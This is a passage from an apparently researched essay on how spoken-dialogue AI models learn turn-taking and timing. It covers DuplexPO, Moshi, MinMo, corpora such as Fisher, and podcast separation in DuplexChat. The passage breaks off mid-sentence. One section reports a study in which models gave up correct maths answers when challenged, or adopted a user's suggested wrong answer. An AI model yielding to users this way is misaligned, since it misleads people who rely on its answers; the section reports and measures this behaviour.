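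In one conversation, a travel assistant opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real user and the base model both said they were fine and thanked the assistant. The post-trained model also said it was fine, then immediately asked for places that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating. Post-trained models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message of this kind, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. These messages resemble the long, eager turns that Mayor and colleagues found in GPT-4's and Claude's imitations of telephone calls.

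The difference was smaller for the order of conversational moves, such as making a request and then adding a detail. Most base models were closer to human behavior, but Qwen2.5 was slightly closer after post-training. The post-trained models were told to simulate a user, while the base models just continued the text, so the prompt may explain some of the results.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found the same tendency in psychology experiments. Base models predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions did, and the gap was wider in newer generations of Qwen models. But further training on human choices made a model better at predicting people in new experiments. So post-training can make a model more human-like if developers train it for that.

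Fine-tuning may even help with some conversational language. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of two small models and found that the post-trained ones seemed better at predicting conversational phrases, though they were worse at predicting text overall.

These comparisons weaken the claim that a model learns little about conversation from writing, at least for typed conversation. They don't extend to Joel's "mm-hm" or the length of Mara's pause. Post-training can't be the reason a text model lacks a sense of timing if its corpus never recorded any timing.

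### When the user says the answer is wrong

Repair also requires a model to respond sensibly when someone objects. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested this with 2,511 maths problems that had an answer and 2,600 that didn't. After each reply they tried three challenges: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer included, and "Shouldn't it be 36?", though 36 was never the right answer.

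For the problems that had an answer, the table gives the range across the three challenges.

| Model | First answer right | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | Over 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97% or more | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 95% | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63–92% | Up to 62% |

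GPT-4o rarely changed its answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned between 31 and 43 percent of its right answers, so a user could learn little from asking whether it was sure. Claude had the best combination of keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, but it made only about 50 mistakes on these problems, too few to say much about how well it corrects them.

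The models had more trouble with the unanswerable problems. In one, there were minus six crayons in each of 16 rows, and Claude calculated that there were minus 96 crayons. All five models gave a numerical answer to more than half of these problems, when they should have objected. After being asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", Claude answered 36 in 1,127 of the 2,600 cases. GPT-4o was no more likely to say 36 after this suggestion than after the other challenges.

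Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings rewards helpfulness and compliance, and so makes models answer when they should object. They didn't test this, and the five models they studied differ in size and pretraining as well as post-training. Still, all five presumably had too little conversation in their training data, so that shortage doesn't easily explain why one model yields too easily and another hardly at all. Newer models have since replaced most of the five and may not behave the same way.

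### Teaching a model when to speak

Post-training can also add conversational skills. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several responses, a formula or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In July 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues published *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, DuplexPO, uses reinforcement learning to teach a full-duplex model when to speak, while leaving what it says largely unchanged.

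They began with a model that had learned to answer spoken questions, mostly from synthetic speech. For timing, they used two existing collections: Fisher, which consists of telephone calls, and Meta's Seamless Interaction. Both give the time of every word. The model takes the place of one of the two people, and training concentrates on windows around the moments when that person spoke. Each window opens one second before the person starts and closes two seconds after they stop, unless it would run into the next one. If the model replaced Joel, these would be the windows:

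| What Joel said | When he said it | Window |
|---|---|---|
| "mm-hm" | 2.8–3.1 seconds | 1.8–3.4 seconds |
| "These ones?" | 4.4–5.0 seconds | 3.4–5.0 seconds |
| "Oh, right" | 6.0–6.4 seconds | 5.0–8.4 seconds |

Up to the start of a window, the model receives the conversation as it really happened. Inside the window, it produces four different continuations, choosing every 0.08 seconds whether to speak. The reward for each continuation has four parts. For an ordinary turn, the first part depends on how close the model's start is to the person's:

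start reward = exp(−d² ÷ 2s²)

Here d is the difference in seconds and s sets the tolerance, which is smaller for early starts (say, 0.25) than for late ones (say, 0.5). Saying "These ones?" at 4.4 seconds would score 1, starting half a second late would score 0.61, and starting half a second early, while Mara was still talking, would score 0.14.

The second part rewards a backchannel that falls on or near the person's own. The third deducts points if the model keeps talking after a barge-in, and the fourth penalises mistakes such as missing a turn or letting a backchannel run on too long. Training then compares each of the four continuations' scores with their average and makes the better continuations more probable. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

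Li and colleagues compared the result with two versions trained without such rewards, one that never learned from the recordings and one that learned to imitate them directly.

| Measure | Without the recordings | Imitating the recordings | DuplexPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in starting time, Fisher | 0.98 s | 1.14 s | 0.69 s |
| Average error in starting time, Seamless | 1.22 s | 1.34 s | 1.03 s |
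| Turns ended in time, Fisher | 92% | 79% | 99% |
| Turns ended in time, Seamless | 79% | 63% | 94% |
| Backchannels ended in time, Fisher | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Backchannels ended in time, Seamless | 79% | 63% | 93% |

As the middle column shows, imitating the recordings made most of these scores worse, while using the same recordings to set the reward made all of them better. So a developer can have suitable data and still get little from it with the wrong training method. DuplexPO also scored slightly higher than the version without recordings on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so better timing didn't make its answers worse.

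The timing is still far from human. An average error of 0.69 seconds is more than three times the usual gap between two people's turns. Li and colleagues also report that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro preferred DuplexPO to the version without recordings in 20 of 26 Fisher conversations, but the model judged them from timestamped transcripts, without the audio.

Timing rewards may matter less when a model has already learned good timing from examples. Removing two such rewards from the training of *CharDuplex* (2026), a full-duplex model that plays characters, made its turn-taking only slightly worse.

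### Scoring meaning and timing separately

DuplexPO's timing rewards don't measure whether a reply makes sense. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, built a model that evaluates both timing and meaning. It takes a two-channel recording and generates one short analysis of what the voice system said and another of when it spoke. It then gives a score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise. If a system asked "Which screws?" during Mara's pause, the words would be reasonable but the timing wrong, so it would score 0, and the second analysis should identify the timing problem.

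Chen and colleagues trained their reward model on about 6,400 synthetic dialogues and 389 real ones, most of them between a person and a machine. It agreed with human judges on 87 percent of real conversations between people and 77 percent of those between a person and a machine. They haven't yet used it to train a voice system, so they have shown only that it can recognise many bad exchanges.

### Where the recordings come back in

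But these rewards depend on recorded conversation too. Every target time in DuplexPO comes from a moment when a real person spoke. When Chen and colleagues left the real dialogues out of their reward model's training, its accuracy on conversations between people and machines fell from 77 to 57 percent. The test had only 44 conversations, so the model got about nine more wrong, but the drop is large enough to suggest that synthetic dialogue was a poor substitute.

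The objection is right that recordings are needed, but the amounts are modest. Li and colleagues used at most about 3,900 hours of natural conversation, compared with 530,000 hours of synthetic speech in the first stage of training. Much of the natural material wasn't new, since Fisher dates from 2004. *CharDuplex* goes further and uses fixed rules to calculate its timing rewards from the times in the model's own practice conversations. A rule that a model must stop soon after an interruption can be written without any recording, but a rule for when Joel should say "mm-hm" is much harder to write.

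Recordings are also an imperfect standard because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the time a person happened to choose isn't the only right one. Joel could have asked "These ones?" a little later, or skipped the "mm-hm", and Mara would hardly have noticed, but DuplexPO would have given him a lower reward. A fairer reward would accept any time at which a reasonable listener might have spoken. An ordinary recording contains only one response to each stretch of talk, so to find that range, developers would need responses from many people, like the 118 listeners in the study of transition points.

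## Does the mix of recordings explain how voice models behave?

If voice models need recorded conversation, the choice of recordings should affect how they behave. In their survey of full-duplex systems, Lu and colleagues go further and argue that current voice models are limited mainly by the range of events in their training data rather than by their design. This is the first point on which the data and design views lead to different predictions.

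### Three types of training data

Lu and colleagues sort training data into three types, according to how much of a conversation it preserves.

| Type | What it would keep of Mara and Joel | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-track speech | Mara's request, with a transcript | How words sound |
| Single-track question and answer | The request, then a complete spoken reply | How to answer aloud |
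| Two-channel conversation | Both voices on separate tracks, from 0.0 to 6.4 seconds | When to wait, start, say "mm-hm" and stop |

A question-and-answer collection pairs spoken requests with spoken replies that were often made separately. If a developer plays a reply 0.2 seconds after the request, the developer chose that gap, rather than someone listening to the request. In a two-channel recording of a conversation, each person decided when to start and stop speaking while listening to the other.

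These types don't cover everything. A podcast also contains natural pauses and changes of speaker, even though it has only one track.

Two-channel recordings are scarce because they are expensive. A developer has to find two people, record each on a separate channel, mark the times precisely, label what happens and protect both people's privacy. Lu and colleagues estimate that an hour costs roughly ten times as much as an hour of ordinary speech recordings.

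### What the public collections contain

The survey lists these collections among the main public sources:

| Collection | Hours | Date | Language | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 260 | 1992 | English | Two-channel telephone |
| CallHome | 60 in English | 1990s | English and five others | Two-channel telephone |
| Fisher | 2,000 | 2003–04 | English | Two-channel telephone |
| AMI | 100 | 2007 | English | Meetings, several channels and video |
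| MagicData-RAMC | 180 | 2022 | Mandarin | Single-track smartphone |
| CANDOR | 850 | 2023 | English | Two-channel video calls |
| Easy Turn | 1,145 | 2025 | English and Mandarin | Labelled examples for turn detectors |
| HumDial Track 2 | 107 | 2026 | English and Mandarin | Two-channel, over 100 speakers |

Lu and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 hours of public two-channel recordings. This is generous because it includes MagicData-RAMC, which their table lists as single-track, and Easy Turn, for which the table gives no number of channels. The collections that the table lists as two-channel total about 3,300 hours, and Fisher makes up three fifths of that. So an open model that learned its timing from public recordings probably learned most of it from telephone calls made over twenty years ago, between people the organisers had paired at random and given a topic.

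Lu and colleagues then checked which events appear in Fisher, CANDOR, MagicData-RAMC, Easy Turn and HumDial. All five contain ordinary changes of speaker, backchannels and hesitations, and all but Easy Turn contain barge-ins. Replies that follow with almost no gap are well represented in the first three but only partly represented in Easy Turn and HumDial.

The recordings contain almost no third-party voices, such as someone else talking in the room. Telephone collections exclude them by design, and CANDOR's quality checks removed recordings with extra speakers. HumDial includes them on purpose, but one of its training sets has only about 120 examples, and none of a user turning to talk to someone else. None of the five includes long stretches in which both people keep talking at once.

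According to the survey, no system it examined handles either event reliably, as we would expect if data were scarce. But developers can sometimes work around a gap in the recordings. FireRedChat, one of the systems surveyed, has a separate component that recognises the user's voice and filters out others. Its developers say it can ignore third parties, and it doesn't need recordings of three-way conversations to do so.

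Long stretches of simultaneous speech are missing from the recordings mostly because people rarely talk that way. Overlaps in telephone calls typically last about 0.2 seconds, so even a much larger collection of ordinary calls would contain few long ones. Lu and colleagues suggest recording debates, conference calls and families at home instead. The gap may also be less of a barrier than they think, because Thinking Machines' interaction model, which they did not examine, can speak at the same time as its user in the company's own tests.

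### The idea of a ceiling

Lu and colleagues argue that the data limits how well a model can behave, while the design determines how efficiently it reaches that limit. For example, no design will learn how to give way from recordings in which nobody interrupts, but a good design will learn more than a poor one from recordings in which people interrupt often. Lu and colleagues restrict the claim to existing kinds of design and to the behaviour that current benchmarks test.

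Lu and colleagues conclude that behaviour follows the training data more closely than the design. Part of their evidence is a comparison of full-duplex models that decide whether to speak as part of generating sound. OmniFlatten puts the user's and the system's speech and text into one long sequence, while SyncLLM alternates between short blocks of each party's speech. Despite this difference, their developers say both models support backchannels and overlapping speech. Mini-Omni2's developers claim neither capability, although the survey places it in the same family as OmniFlatten.

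However, this comparison depends partly on what developers chose to claim. Lu and colleagues combined those claims with their own reading of each paper, and they warn that a missing claim doesn't mean a system fails. A model that was never tested on backchannels gets the same blank as one that ignored them. Mini-Omni2 also differs from OmniFlatten because users can interrupt it only by saying "Stop Omni", and more natural conversation in its training data wouldn't remove that restriction.

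Lu and colleagues also use the thesis to explain why open models lag behind commercial ones. Companies can collect conversations continuously from call centres and voice assistants, so they may well have better data. But they seldom disclose how much they have or what it contains, and Lu and colleagues concede that outsiders can't compare it with the data used for open models. Companies can also afford larger models and more computing power, which could produce the same gap.

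Their other two pieces of evidence are individual systems, Moshi and MinMo, whose developers describe the training in enough detail to check.

### How Moshi learned

*Moshi* (2024) describes a model of the same name, in which each 0.08-second step contains 17 values, one from each of 17 parallel streams. Eight encode Moshi's own voice, eight encode the user's voice, and one encodes the text of what Moshi is saying. During training, Moshi learns to predict all 17. In use, it discards its prediction of the user's voice and uses the actual audio instead.

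If Moshi took Joel's place, the user's eight values at 2.8 seconds would encode Mara's voice, and Moshi's own eight would encode the start of "mm-hm". At most other steps during her request, Moshi's values would encode near-silence.

The text value helps Moshi decide what to say. The developers trained a version without it, which correctly answered 21 percent of one set of spoken questions, compared with 62 percent for the full model. The differences on two other sets were similar. So text is very useful even to a voice model that takes in and produces sound directly.

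Moshi's training had five stages. The last column is calculated from the number of training steps and the amount of audio in each, and it includes repeated audio.

| Stage | Material | Hours in the collection | Hours processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Web pages, Wikipedia and scientific articles | None | None |
| Single-track audio | Mostly English speech, with all speakers mixed | 7 million | About 8 million |
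| Simulated two-track audio | The same audio, divided by software | 7 million | About 720,000 |
| Natural conversation | Fisher | 2,000 | About 6,700 |
| Assistant training | Synthetic dialogue | Over 20,000 | About 81,000 |

For the simulated two-track stage, software detected when each person was speaking. The developers chose one speaker, put all the sound from that person's active moments on one track, and put the rest on the other. If they had split a single-track recording of Mara and Joel this way and chosen Joel, his track from 2.8 to 3.1 seconds would contain both his "mm-hm" and her words, while hers would be silent. *Moshi* describes this material as far from sufficient for learning natural conversation, because speech on the two tracks never overlaps and the inactive speaker's track is perfectly silent.

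Fisher was meant to fill that gap. Moshi's developers made 10,000 training steps with 40 minutes of calls in each:

10,000 × 40 ÷ 60 ≈ 6,700 hours

That is a little over three passes through the collection. They then trained Moshi to be an assistant, using conversations that a language model wrote and a speech synthesiser voiced. They used their other 170 hours of recorded two-channel conversation only to train the synthesiser.

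Lu and colleagues treat Fisher as the source of Moshi's turn-taking. It may be, since no other training stage included natural conversation with the speakers on separate tracks. But they acknowledge that Moshi's developers reported no version trained without Fisher. In the final stage, Moshi also processed about twelve times as much synthetic dialogue as it had Fisher audio. Good turn-taking could have come from either source, and the final stage could have weakened habits learned from Fisher.

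### What MinMo took from its 4,000 hours

In MinMo, a system from the Chinese company Alibaba, a text model writes the replies, and a small component reads the text model's internal state to decide when to start or stop speaking. *MinMo* (2025) reports that this component has about 18 million of the system's roughly 8 billion adjustable numbers. The component learned from about 4,000 of the 1.4 million hours of speech used to train MinMo. Around 3,000 of those hours were natural conversation, from Fisher, AliMeeting (a collection of meetings) and the company's own recordings, and the other 1,000 were simulated.

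The developers didn't label the events by hand. Their rules treated one speaker as the assistant and placed the start of its turn at the exact moment the user finished. After the assistant finished, they placed the user's next turn at a randomly chosen gap, T, with a mean of 0.6 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4. If T follows a normal distribution and the developers kept negative values, the chance that the user starts early is:

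P(T < 0) = Φ(−0.6 ÷ 0.4) = Φ(−1.5) ≈ 0.07

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. About 7 percent of the user's turns would begin in overlap, compared with about 30 percent of speaker changes in real telephone calls. If Joel were the assistant, the rules would make him start "These ones?" at 4.2 seconds instead of 4.4. Mara would answer, on average, 0.6 seconds after he finished, though she actually started 0.1 seconds before he finished. The labels therefore lose some of the timing that makes natural recordings valuable.

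The component still correctly recognised 81 percent of the user's backchannels in Fisher and 71 percent in AliMeeting. With the loosest timing tolerance, its F1 score for detecting when the assistant should start speaking was 0.88 on Fisher, 0.80 on AliMeeting and 0.99 on simulated conversations. With the strictest tolerance, the scores were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.79. These tests cover only starting and stopping, and the component cannot choose to say "mm-hm" while the user talks.

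Lu and colleagues credit this performance largely to the 4,000 hours, and say that similar components trained on less data do worse. Freeze-Omni may be an example. It has a similar design but learned its timing from 60,000 question-and-answer dialogues, and in Full-Duplex-Bench it often failed to respond when the speaker had finished. But it also uses a different text model and learned from much less speech overall. *MinMo* reports no version trained on fewer hours of conversation, and it attributes part of the component's success to the text model's understanding of language, which would mean that some of MinMo's timing comes from training on written text.

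### What Moshi did in conversation

In *Talking Turns*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how Moshi behaved with real users. Eleven people, mostly the researchers and their colleagues, talked to Moshi for about four hours in total, and to a chained system for about the same time. In the chained system, a detector of speech and silence decided when the user had finished speaking.

To judge the timing, the researchers trained a separate model on 2,000 Switchboard calls. Every 0.04 seconds, it uses up to 30 seconds of earlier sound to predict what should happen next: the speaker continues, the listener backchannels, the turn changes, one person interrupts, or nobody talks. If it predicts a change of speaker after Mara says "this side?" and the system stays silent, the silence counts against the system.

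Given one moment when an event occurred and one when it didn't, this judge ranked them correctly about 92 percent of the time on Switchboard calls not used to train it. It did almost as well overall on Fisher, but for backchannels it ranked the moments correctly only 83 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent on Switchboard.

| Share of total time | People in Switchboard | Moshi | Chained system |
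|---|---|---|---|
| Silence between turns | 3.7% | 11.8% | 32.5% |
| Both speaking | 6.7% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Moshi's totals were much closer to people's than the chained system's were. The judge's results showed faults that don't appear in the totals. Moshi interrupted too aggressively and at unlikely moments, and it usually kept talking when the user interrupted. Both systems sometimes stayed silent when the user wanted a reply, rarely produced backchannels, and gave too few signs that they were going to keep talking.

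Moshi had processed each Fisher call about three times, and people in those calls backchannel constantly and stop when someone interrupts. So a model can train on recordings that contain an event without learning to handle it well, which makes a list of the events in a corpus a poor guide to how a model will behave. The recordings could still set a ceiling on what a model learns, since Moshi may have fallen short of it.

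Moshi was trained on 2,000 hours of calls, but it was less likely to stop when the user interrupted than the chained system, which timed its turns with a simple rule based on a speech detector, not from examples of conversation. The same rule could also make a system stop when the user says "mm-hm", so it isn't a general replacement for learning from conversation.

The judge also learned its preferences from one kind of recording, telephone conversations between people. Someone asking an assistant for help may want fewer interruptions and fewer signs of interest. The chained system used a very small language model, so it represents turn-based systems poorly. Both systems date from 2024, and today's best voice models no longer have their faults, but those faults still show what one model did after learning from Fisher.

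### The same data with two designs

*How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, by Lu and colleagues, compares the two full-duplex models described earlier after the same training, which makes it easier to separate the effect of design from that of data. The single-stream model answered 72 percent of interruptions, compared with 32 percent for the model that keeps the user's speech in a separate store.

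The design also affected how well the models used their knowledge. On one set of spoken questions, 51 percent of the single-stream model's spoken answers were correct, compared with 38 percent for the model with the separate store. On a harder set, the figures were 18 and 8 percent. The models differed less in how often they carried on when the user said something like "mm-hm". The single-stream model did so 96 percent of the time, and the other model 86 percent.

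The model with the separate store can't have been at a ceiling set by the data, at least for interruptions, because another design reached 72 percent with the same data. A better design might go higher still. The thesis as Lu and colleagues state it in their survey is weak here, because a supporter can explain a bad result by saying the design fell short of the ceiling, and a good one by saying the ceiling was high. The thesis makes a firm prediction only if the ceiling can be estimated separately.

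The Hong Kong team also changed how they trained the single-stream model. Varying its delay before yielding raised its score by up to 14 points. Removing the special markers that showed where interruptions occurred in the training data cut the share of interruptions it answered from 72 to 56 percent and increased the time it took to stop talking from 0.7 to 1.9 seconds. Removing the markers therefore mattered about as much as changing the delay, though the conversations were otherwise the same. A developer who compares two collections only by their hours will miss differences like this.

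The team used synthetic speech to build about 36,000 hours of dialogue with interruptions and backchannels, so the experiment doesn't show how either model would respond to 2,000 hours of Fisher.

### The same design with four mixes

The closest thing to the opposite experiment is a Japanese study, *Effects of Dialogue Corpora Properties on Fine-Tuning a Moshi-Based Spoken Dialogue Model* (Abe, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), which trained four versions of the released Moshi model on Japanese speech. All four were trained first on J-Chat, 69,000 hours of podcasts and YouTube videos, and last on Tabidachi, 115 hours of people consulting a travel agent. In between, one was trained on a cleaned part of J-Chat, one on CSJ, a collection of formal speech, one on both, and one on neither.

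On average, speakers overlap about five times every 20 seconds in the J-Chat podcasts and four times in its YouTube videos, but only 1.2 times in Tabidachi, where one person does most of the talking. To test the models, the researchers gave each one 10 seconds of a travel conversation that wasn't in its training data and had it generate the next 20.

| Training between J-Chat and Tabidachi | Hours added | Overlaps per 20 seconds in the added recordings | Overlaps per 20 seconds from the model |
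|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 0.98 |
| CSJ | 12 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Cleaned J-Chat | 300 | 3.86 | 0.66 |
| Cleaned J-Chat and CSJ | 312 | 3.86 and 2.30 | 0.82 |

The model produced a third fewer overlaps when cleaned J-Chat was added to its training data. If it had simply absorbed the habits of its recordings, its overlaps should have increased, because cleaned J-Chat has more than three times as many as Tabidachi. Abe and colleagues suggest that cleaned J-Chat teaches clearly separated turns, but that explanation doesn't fit their own overlap counts. The comparison used one model per mix and no measure of chance variation, so the drop may mean little.

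All four versions produced fewer than one overlap per 20 seconds, close to the rate in the travel conversations and far below the rate in J-Chat's 69,000 hours of recordings. This suggests that a small collection at the end of training can affect timing more than a huge one at the beginning, and it is some of the better evidence that recordings shape timing. But every test began with a travel conversation, so the models may have just continued in the same style. Repeating the test with podcast conversations as the opening could help distinguish between these explanations.

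Abe and colleagues didn't test their conclusion that the rhythm of a collection matters more than its size. They never changed the size while keeping the rhythm the same, and the four versions of the model were trained on between 115 and 427 hours of recordings after J-Chat. Their figures for gaps are also hard to interpret because, in every collection they measured, speaking time and gaps add up to more than the 20 seconds available, even after allowing for overlap.

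### An experiment that would settle it

To settle the question, a team would have to train several copies of one model on different mixes of recordings, with the same amount of computing for each. They could start from a copy of Moshi saved just before it learned from Fisher. CANDOR's 850 hours limit how much natural conversation the versions could share, so 800 hours would be a reasonable amount:

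| Version | Two-sided material before assistant training |
|---|---|
| A | 800 hours of Fisher |
| B | 800 hours of CANDOR |
| C | 800 hours of synthetic dialogue |
| D | 400 hours of Fisher and 400 of synthetic dialogue |
| E | None, with the same number of steps on simulated two-track audio |

All five would then go through the same assistant training. The team should train each version more than once to measure chance variation, and test it with people who aren't in any of the collections. The tests should cover pauses, barge-ins and the model's own backchannels separately, since one kind of recording might help with some of these and not others. Comparing A with E would provide the missing test of Moshi without Fisher.

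The team could look for the ceiling by repeating version A with 100, 200 and 400 hours of recordings, then again with a second full-duplex design. If Lu and colleagues' survey is right, the better design will improve faster per added hour, but both will level off at about the same score, and that score will change with the mix. If the two designs level off at clearly different scores on the same recordings, then design limits behaviour too, and collecting more of the same conversation won't close the gap.

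A team could train ten versions of Moshi with roughly a tenth of the original audio processing if it repeated only the Fisher and assistant stages. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues report in *moshika pytorch bf16*, the information page for a released version of Moshi, that the original training used 1,016 Nvidia H100 processors, but most of that work came before Fisher. The Fisher and assistant stages together processed about 88,000 hours of audio, around 1 percent of what the earlier stages did. However, the released model has already learned from Fisher, as had all four of the Japanese versions before their own training began. The team would therefore need an earlier copy from Moshi's developers or would have to repeat the earlier stages.

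## Can separated or synthetic speech replace recorded conversation?

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues estimated that the world's public two-channel recordings totaled about 5,000 hours. A month later, in *DuplexChat*, Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026) released a collection more than 80 times as large, with 282,634 hours in English and 132,723 in Japanese. They took existing podcasts and used software to put each speaker on a separate track.

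Other developers have a language model write conversations and a speech synthesiser voice them. If either separated or synthetic speech works, nobody has to pay thousands of people to talk to each other. But a model trained on either will also learn whatever mistakes the software makes about who spoke and when.

### From a podcast to two tracks

DuplexChat starts from a public index of podcasts and processes them in stages.

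| Stage | What the software does | What it throws away |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing shows | Keeps shows tagged with the right language | Duplicates and music shows |
| Cleaning | Downloads each episode | Episodes longer than three hours, which are mostly music or long streams |
| Finding who speaks when | Labels each stretch of talk with a speaker and cuts at silences of five seconds or more | Clips with a third voice, clips under ten seconds, and clips in which one person does over 80 percent of the talking |
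| Separating and restoring | Puts each voice on its own track and removes noise and echo | Background sound, and sometimes speech |

The average clip lasts just over a minute. Nakata and colleagues processed every Japanese show in the index, so the Japanese data can't grow much. They processed only about 2 percent of the English shows, and if the rest are similar, the same method could produce around 14 million hours.

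Moshi's developers had also divided single-track audio in two, but the speech on their two tracks never overlapped. DuplexChat's last stage is supposed to preserve overlapping speech. At 2.8 seconds, it should put Joel's "mm-hm" on one track and Mara's "so I can fix this side" on the other.

DialogueSidon separates and cleans the voices together because doing either step first works poorly (Nakata, Saito and colleagues, 2026). Cleaning software is usually designed for one speaker, so it tends to treat a second voice as noise and remove it. Most separation software is designed for clean sound, so it doesn't work well on a recording that hasn't been cleaned.

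DialogueSidon first makes a rough estimate of each voice, in a compressed form that a decoder can turn back into sound. It then refines both estimates together with a method called diffusion. In training, the developers add random noise to the correct answer, and the model learns to remove it:

noisy version = α × correct version + σ × random noise

As they add more noise, α decreases and σ increases. In use, the model starts from noise and removes it in 30 steps, guided by the recording and the rough estimates. The developers first tried to predict the answer directly, but this blurred the speech and often lost words and overlaps.

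The two output tracks also have no natural order, so a perfect separation would count as a failure if Joel's voice came out on the track meant for Mara. To avoid this, training compares the estimated tracks with the real ones in both orders and uses the better match.

To learn all this, the model needs real two-channel recordings as examples of the correct output. It was trained on 2,226 hours of telephone calls, 88 percent of them from Fisher, with each call mixed down to one degraded track in four different ways. DuplexChat therefore still depends on recorded calls, though it produces far more hours of audio than it needs for training.

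Training on real conversation made a large difference. On excerpts from Switchboard, an older program trained on mixtures of monologues had a word error rate of 80 percent. Retraining the same program on the telephone calls reduced this to 34 percent, and DialogueSidon reached 14 percent. Listeners also rated the sound quality and whether each track kept to one speaker, but not the timing. They gave DialogueSidon 3.9 out of 5 and the retrained program 3.5.

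### What happens to the overlaps

The developers also checked, moment by moment, whether each person's separated track contained speech when that person was speaking. On Switchboard, the tracks did so 94 percent of the time. People in Switchboard calls speak at once only about 7 percent of the time, so errors in the other 6 percent could leave nearly every overlap intact or spoil most of them. The developers don't report accuracy for overlaps alone.

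Accuracy was similar for telephone calls in German, French and Spanish, but only 80 percent for Japanese and 70 percent for Mandarin. These tests were small, with less than seven minutes of talk per language. Still, nearly a third of DuplexChat is Japanese.

If the software deletes Joel's "mm-hm", a model trained on his track learns that a listener stays silent at that point. If it puts the "mm-hm" on Mara's track, she seems to be agreeing with herself in the middle of a sentence. The software can also leave a trace of Mara's voice on Joel's track, which looks like an overlap that never happened.

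DuplexChat's turn-taking statistics could contain errors of this last kind. In the English clips, both people are speaking 10 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 7 percent in the studies of American telephone calls. About 48 percent of speaker changes involve overlap, compared with 30 percent in calls. But podcasters may be livelier than strangers on the phone. The measurement method could also matter, because it joins stretches of speech less than half a second apart and can therefore count a short pause as talking.

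The Japanese clips have more backchannels than the English ones (5.6 per minute compared with 3.1), and both people speak at once 21 percent of the time. Nakata and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier research on the two languages, which is encouraging. But voices leaking between tracks would also increase the apparent overlap, and the separation is less reliable in Japanese. The researchers compared DuplexChat's sound quality with Fisher's but didn't measure turn-taking in Fisher the same way. Mixing some Fisher calls to one track, separating them again and counting the overlaps before and after would show how much the software changes the count. Calls that DialogueSidon hadn't been trained on would make a better test.

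Even perfect separation can't add what podcasts lack. The pipeline rejects clips with a third voice, so a model can't learn from the remaining clips to ignore someone else in the room. The pipeline also cuts a clip wherever both people are silent for five seconds, as Mara and Joel might be while he searches the tray. Podcasters talk for an audience, and their recordings are often edited. They rarely need to work on a task together, and they have little reason to interrupt a long answer the way people interrupt an assistant.

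This mismatch could affect what a model says as well as its timing. Abe and colleagues found that their Japanese version of Moshi was less coherent when trained on material unlike its final task.

### Writing the conversation instead

Synthetic dialogue lets developers choose the task. *The Silent Thought* (2026) presents this as an advantage over Fisher, whose casual conversations between equals don't teach a model to be a helpful assistant. Its developers generated 530,000 hours of speech for a model to continue and 90,000 hours of questions and answers.

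SyncLLM was an earlier attempt to combine a lot of synthetic speech with a little real conversation. *Beyond Turn-Based Interfaces* (Veluri, Peloquin and colleagues, 2024) describes training it on 212,000 hours of speech synthesized from written dialogue and about 2,000 hours of real conversation, which was less than 1 percent of the total.

They started from Llama 3, a text model that had learned the order of words but not how long anything takes. To add timing, they divided the sound into blocks of equal length, alternating between the two speakers, with a marker to show whose block came next. The model can then track time by counting blocks. If each block lasted 0.2 seconds, Mara's pause would fill three or four of her blocks, and Joel's "mm-hm" would fill one or two of his.

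In its developers' tests, SyncLLM's conversations made more sense than those of the best earlier models and sounded about as natural. The developers also had two versions of the model, trained on different data, talk to each other with simulated network delays of up to 0.24 seconds, and the conversation still worked. According to *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026), by researchers at Tencent, SyncLLM learned from the synthetic speech to keep the two streams synchronised, while the overlaps came from Fisher. SyncLLM is therefore good evidence that a developer can get good results from a small amount of real conversation by adding synthetic speech, but it doesn't show that synthetic speech is enough alone.

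Generating speech on this scale is also expensive. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid much of that cost by starting from Qwen3-Omni, a model that already understands speech but only takes turns. The developers leave that model unchanged and train the rest of the system to listen while speaking.

### Five recipes and one random gap

In their survey, Lu and colleagues describe five ways to make or prepare synthetic two-channel dialogue:

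| Recipe | How it works | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Two voices | A language model writes a script and a synthesiser voices both parts | Clean turns, with no overlap |
| Added overlaps | Some turns start before the previous one ends | Very quick replies and some barge-ins |
| Added backchannels | Software finds short signals in existing dialogue and inserts them at random while the assistant is talking | Backchannels from the user |
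| Marked silence | A marker in the training sequence shows when the system should stay silent | Pauses that the model can learn to respect |
| Marked time | SyncLLM's markers divide the sequence into blocks | A sense of duration |

The last two recipes help a model learn from dialogue but don't make the dialogue more natural. The third needs existing dialogue with backchannels, and developers don't have enough of it.

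Lu and colleagues conclude that none of the recipes can produce long stretches of simultaneous speech or a third person's voice. They think developers could add a third voice with a few months of engineering. By September 2026, Tencent's researchers had included remarks to a third person in their synthetic dialogues. Long simultaneous speech is harder, because someone has to write two speeches that both make sense when each speaker can hear the other.

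The second recipe requires a rule for when each turn starts. If negative draws count as overlaps, MinMo's random gaps make about 6.7 percent of the user's turns start early. With the mean of 0.6 seconds and standard deviation of 0.4, the average overlap is:

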